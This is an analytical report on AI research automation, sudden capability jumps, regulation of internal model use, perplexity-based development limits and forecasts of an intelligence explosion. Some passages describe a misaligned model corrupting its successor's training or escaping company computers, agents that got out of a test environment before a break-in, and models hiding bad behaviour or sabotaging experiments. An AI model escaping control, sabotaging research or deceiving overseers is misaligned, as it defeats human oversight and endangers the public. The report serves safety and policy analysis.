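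Both leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, had unreleased models in late 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that a chart Anthropic published on 4 December includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The August model had therefore existed for at least three months. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, which came out the same month. A similar chart from OpenAI includes an unreleased model from November.

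Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March, but the public did not get a model of roughly that level, Claude Fable 5, until June.

An unreleased model's lead over released models matters more than its age. If Fable 5.2 has overtaken the August model, the August model no longer gives Anthropic an advantage. The company's own index had recently been rising by about 29 points a year, so each 2.4 points of lead equal about one month of progress.

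Rivals have usually caught up within months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's first reasoning model. For models that anyone can download, Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis titled *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index also suggests a gap of about four months between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

These comparisons leave out the time before release. If a lab uses a model for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it four months after release, the lab has had a seven-month lead. If research ran at five times its old rate, those seven months would produce as much progress as almost three years did before.

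### From a jump to a catastrophe

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe three ways an intelligence explosion could lead to disaster. They mean a sustained acceleration, but a single jump equal to a year or more of progress could create some of the same dangers.

Harmful abilities might arrive before society can test for or defend against them. AI could help design viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. Tests can also fall behind, as METR's older tasks did before it introduced longer ones in November 2026.

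Safety research may also speed up less than other AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it may be harder to automate because its results are harder to measure, especially if models hide their bad behaviour. Suppose a safeguard would take a year to develop at today's pace. If AI makes safety research twice as fast and capability research five times as fast, the safeguard will be ready in six months, but by then capability will have advanced as much as it would in two and a half years at today's pace.

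People could also lose the ability to check research done by AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and what it gets. The gap may grow because agents produce more work than people can read, and because researchers who stop doing the work themselves forget the details they would need to spot mistakes. But agents leave fuller records than people, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff would not accept.

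If oversight fails, a model with goals its developers did not intend could corrupt the training of its successor or escape from the company's computers. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened after a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment.

The third danger is that one company or state gains a decisive lead. Rival firms, courts and foreign governments could no longer restrain an organisation that could vastly out-think them. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first. Leaders who could run a government with AI would also need the cooperation of fewer people to seize power.

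Chan and colleagues give several reasons why none of this may happen. AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society time to respond. Even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technological progress much, because people would still have to run physical experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations. AI could also speed up safety research, and its spread to rivals could preserve checks on power.

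The events of 2026 support the first of these points, since AI's most striking advances were in mathematics and hacking. But early hacking ability is worrying because an agent could use it to escape. Slow physical experiments would delay new weapons and medicines but not an escape or a cyber attack, so they are a better reason to doubt a sudden technological revolution than to doubt a loss of control. The spread of AI to rivals offers less protection if the leading company keeps its best models to itself.

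### What outsiders can find out

A released model produces warnings even if its developer publishes nothing, because customers complain, researchers test it and rivals study it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an internal model produces none of these warnings. It may also be more dangerous than the public version, because companies sometimes use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read private code or start training runs.

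Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treated internal use as of January 2026:

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its "own use" | A general account of the company's safety process, and reports of serious incidents. Detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
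| California's SB 53 | Yes, but one key duty depends on "extensive" use, which the law does not define | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and most safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | The same summaries, most incidents within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a US federal bill) | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant systems applies only to release outside the company | Code, training data and the model itself, if officials ask |

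None of these rules would reliably warn officials of a jump in capability. A quarterly summary could arrive almost three months late, and it would not include the test results behind the company's conclusions. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At a steady pace, that share would rise 15 percentage points between quarterly reports.

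Between reports, the company decides which changes are important enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. Each change may look minor, but by March the system can do much more. A large jump would be harder to dismiss as minor, but officials would still have to rely on the company's description of it.

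The federal bill would let officials demand much more, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. Legal thresholds may be another weakness. Kwon and Casper's example of a system covered by the bill takes 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, each used fewer operations than that in a single training run.

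Better indicators could fill some of these gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki wants regulators to make labs publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures that would help, and recommends four as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments:

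- how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments
- how a company divides its computing power between activities
- what share of its research spending goes on computing.

These four measures would help reveal a lab that was handing its research over to AI. The division of computing power might also reveal a lab that was putting most of its chips into a single training run. But none of the four would show that a researcher had found a far better algorithm. To detect that, officials would need another of the 14 measures, the yearly fall in the computation required for a given level of performance, and they would need it more than once a year.

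An evaluator inside the company could learn of a jump in capability within days. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding independent auditors or supervisors in some AI companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. They also suggest requiring independent tests before a company uses a model internally.

Labs have voluntarily begun to give independent evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

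These agreements speed up warnings to a few outsiders more than to the public, which still cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's October findings. The evaluators also have no power to stop a company from using a model, so for their early knowledge to be useful in an emergency, they would need permission to alert a regulator that does.

### Limits based on perplexity

Some proposals would slow development before a jump in capability becomes dangerous. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed basing limits on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

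A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to everything that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*) over all tokens

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15, so it was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

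Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposed safeguards, developers would agree on how to test such models by the time anyone first used them, including internally. They would also commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and would cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

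Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

A lab can measure perplexity as soon as the main training run ends, before further training and release. A limit based on perplexity could therefore catch a jump in the base model earlier than tests of a finished product would.

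There might still be little time to respond. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, all measured on OpenAI's own code, so it may not apply to other kinds of text.

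Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that labs could game the measure. Their extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, and it would appear to be safely within any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

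Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln(*p*) adding up to 1,260 for each. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their log-perplexities are 0.97 and 0.70. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set.

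A more serious problem is that perplexity does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar prediction errors after their main training but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A perplexity limit would have missed this difference, which equals about 17 months of progress at the recent rate if the scores are on Epoch AI's scale.

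Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how common such gains are. Among open reasoning models with equally good base models, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier (95% range 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave similarly, a strict cap would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect might be smaller because, as Kaplan warns, labs would have more reason to invest in reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may be good enough for labs to produce a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone.

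A cap could even cause a jump, because researchers would keep finding better training methods that their lab could not yet use in a larger model. If they worked at half their usual speed during a six-month cap, the lab would have three months of unused progress when the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, and developers could raise the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on better training methods too, and they want an independent body to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal does not specify.

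### Limits on the growth of capability

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). A limit on overall capability could catch gains from reinforcement learning that a perplexity limit would miss.

Such a limit would depend on a reliable measure of capability. Suppose the government allowed a gain of six points a quarter on an index that normally rises by four. If the index had an error of three points, a model that had gained eight might appear to have gained only five, and would pass. A limit might therefore stop a jump equal to a year's progress but miss one equal to several months' progress, about the size of Mythos Preview's.

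The government would also have to test each model as soon as the lab has trained it. Evaluators can't measure a jump in capability before then, and the limit would prevent little harm if staff were already using the model. Neither kind of limit would reveal a sudden speed-up in research before it produced a better model. Evaluators with access to the lab's research records might notice the speed-up, so their presence is at least as important as the limit.

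Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. The draft might also come too late, because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and the growth limits were among those measures, the limits would take effect in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

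## What researchers and forecasters expect

The harm an 18-month delay would do depends on how soon AI research speeds up, and expectations about the timing differ widely. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025.

The team invited 182 people. Of the 25 who agreed, seven had published on the subject, eight came from workshops at leading AI conferences, and ten came through professional contacts and recommendations. To get a range of views, the team asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at frontier labs, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The remaining five participants worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

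Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then at AI research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

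Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. There were exceptions. One professor saw nothing to stop AI from automating a PhD student's work through a huge search over training choices. One lab researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" and expected gradual change.

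Lab staff said they discuss these scenarios at work, encouraged by their leaders, and have seen earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress also tend to join the labs, so working at one may not be what convinced them.

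The academics' doubts are compatible with sudden progress. Someone who thinks a conceptual breakthrough is missing will probably expect powerful AI later, but has more reason to expect a jump when the breakthrough comes.

We can now compare predictions from two of the interviews with what happened. A lab researcher thought that a 40-hour time horizon was about five doublings away, at four months each, which would put it in spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra had roughly reached that level by November 2026. The PhD student expected AI to find significantly better ways to train models within one or two years. When Epoch AI tested that ability a year later, leading models could not do it reliably, although the two years do not end until autumn 2027.

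### Forecasts of a jump

Few people have estimated how likely a sudden jump in capability is. In an online discussion after the first reasoning models appeared, one commenter gave about a 10% chance that very powerful AI will come from an algorithmic breakthrough made over about a month, starting from systems well below that level. The commenter gave about 40% to a slower version, in which methods invented within the previous year have made progress much faster for a while. Both percentages are estimates of how powerful AI will arrive, not of the chance of a breakthrough in any particular year.

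The commenter favoured gradual change mainly because most advances are incremental. Even reasoning models, arguably the largest publicly known advance of that period, came gradually. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1. The commenter added that labs test improvements at small scale first, which probably smooths progress somewhat.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts a jump in capability so sharp that nobody would deploy the new kind of AI, even inside a lab, before it was able to take over. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems do most of the research that leads to superintelligence. Getting there takes millions of person-years of work in that scenario, while Byrnes thinks 30 or fewer might be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects progress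 to come from improvements that build on one another, in models, tools and the software connecting agents, rather than from a single breakthrough.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

Most forecasts are about acceleration or when AI will reach some level. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary of a forecast by Christiano. Patel gave his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

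| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Software intelligence explosion within three years | 10% to 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
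| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

According to Patel's summary of the debate, Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an explosion in AI progress by the start of 2029, about two years after the conversation. Such an explosion would bring roughly ten years of progress in six months from a fixed stock of chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is consistent with the first forecast because it leaves half of the probability for earlier dates.

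Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate a lot once AI research is fully automated, and thinks weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. His forecast and Christiano's both assume that nobody slows the companies down. Christiano's date is consistent with his earlier view that AI's impact would grow smoothly, since a steep enough curve can reach superintelligence within a year without a jump. Forethought's 57% chance of three years' progress in one year applies only after a company has automated its research, so it is not comparable with these forecasts.

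### The argument from mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, so settling thousands of minor conjectures has limited value, whereas a lab mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model and can use one without knowing why it works. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier because many already knew that attention, its central mechanism, was valuable. Agents have the persistence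 and breadth of knowledge to find such combinations of known ideas.

Cindy Wu, a critic on the social network X, objected that someone has to define the score first, and that turning a vague aim into a measure that models cannot game is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests several measures that would suit any kind of AI, including how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

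These measures can be checked, but doing so can take a lot of computing. Testing a new training method requires at least one training run, whereas a computer can check a proposed proof without training anything. Testing 10,000 methods, each with 1% of the computing of a full run, would use as much computing as 100 full runs. Smaller tests would use less but can miss ideas whose value grows with scale. Results in mathematics are therefore good evidence that agents can search well, but weaker evidence of how quickly they could search for training methods.

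### The case against a runaway

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). He still expects AI to progress very fast compared with nearly any other technology. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says he could be the next to do so.

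*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's four reasons. Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress will need exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI's results had already made this last point doubtful in September, and METR's assessment of Anthropic has since weakened it further, but the other three reasons do not depend on it.

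Naam adds that labs may need better AI just to maintain the current pace of progress. If the same amount of progress took twice as much research effort each year, and AI agents supplied all the extra effort, they would be doing seven-eighths of the work after three years without progress speeding up. The growing share of research that Claude leads, which Patel cites as evidence of acceleration, could therefore also mean that the work is getting harder.

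Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because the returns to research effort could still be above 1.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. An agent showed the same gap in the shadow evaluations, which Kapoor helped to run. It did the engineering well but abandoned promising ideas too soon.

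If the gap persists, the slower work will limit overall speed. In the hypothetical ten-day research cycle, making coding and experiments ten times as fast without speeding up decisions makes the whole cycle only 3.6 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. That could be true even if AI capability jumped.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls it very unlikely that AI progress will go from twice its usual speed to 100 times within a few years, as it does in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's figure includes model training time, which faster coding does little to shorten.

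The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and calls forecasts of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 "completely baseless" because, she argues, nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build something smarter than people. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same argument would rule out forecasts of any new technology, since nobody can fully describe an invention before making it. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't support a forecast of 2030 or any other date.

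### What the forecasts are worth

The participants' reasons in the interview study are more useful than its percentages. Of the 25 participants, 20 (80%) considered automated AI research a leading risk. If only a quarter of the 157 people who were invited but did not take part agree, the share among everyone invited is about a third. Some participants were recruited through contacts from an AI safety training programme, which probably made the sample more worried than the field as a whole. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. One of them worked alone to develop the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for its charts.

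Public forecasters often rely on the same evidence and know one another. Patel, like others, relies on METR's assessment and the labs' figures on agent use, and thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with the essay. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a community that has come to hold three views together: AI will soon automate its own research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Evidence for the first view does not necessarily support the other two.

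Shared information makes agreement less informative. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.8.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic's June warning came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that AI writing more code shows the technology is helpful, rather than "a great leap". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school saw some marketing in Anthropic's account but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". People who work at labs do not always give higher odds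 than those who don't, since Erdil works at one and gives much lower odds than Kokotajlo, who does not.

People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) finds that Karpathy, Patel and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and Anthropic's Favaro and Clark reserve it for fully autonomous growth. By the first definition it has already begun, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it is near.

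### The facts in dispute

One real disagreement is about the strength of the feedback. Suppose each unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to bring *k* further units, which bring *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 / (1 − *k*)

Naam's estimate implies a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2, so one unit of progress would eventually become 1.1 to 1.25. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity currently rises by about 9% per index point, compared with the 15% needed for self-sustaining progress. That suggests a *k* of about 0.6, which would turn one unit into 2.5. The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but the difference is large enough to explain much of the disagreement about runaway progress.

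Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. He doubts there is enough evidence to expect the feedback to continue through many tenfold gains. Existing estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips fall on both sides of the critical value, so they cannot settle the question.

Patel agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of AI research fits that description. A lab could help settle this by recording how often its important advances came from improving an existing score, how often someone first had to choose a new question, and how much each test cost.

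Forecasts of a jump depend largely on whether an undiscovered algorithm could work well with little computing power and little further development. Byrnes thinks one could, but the history of the Transformer suggests otherwise. People who agree with Byrnes have little reason to change their forecasts when progress in today's models speeds up or slows down.
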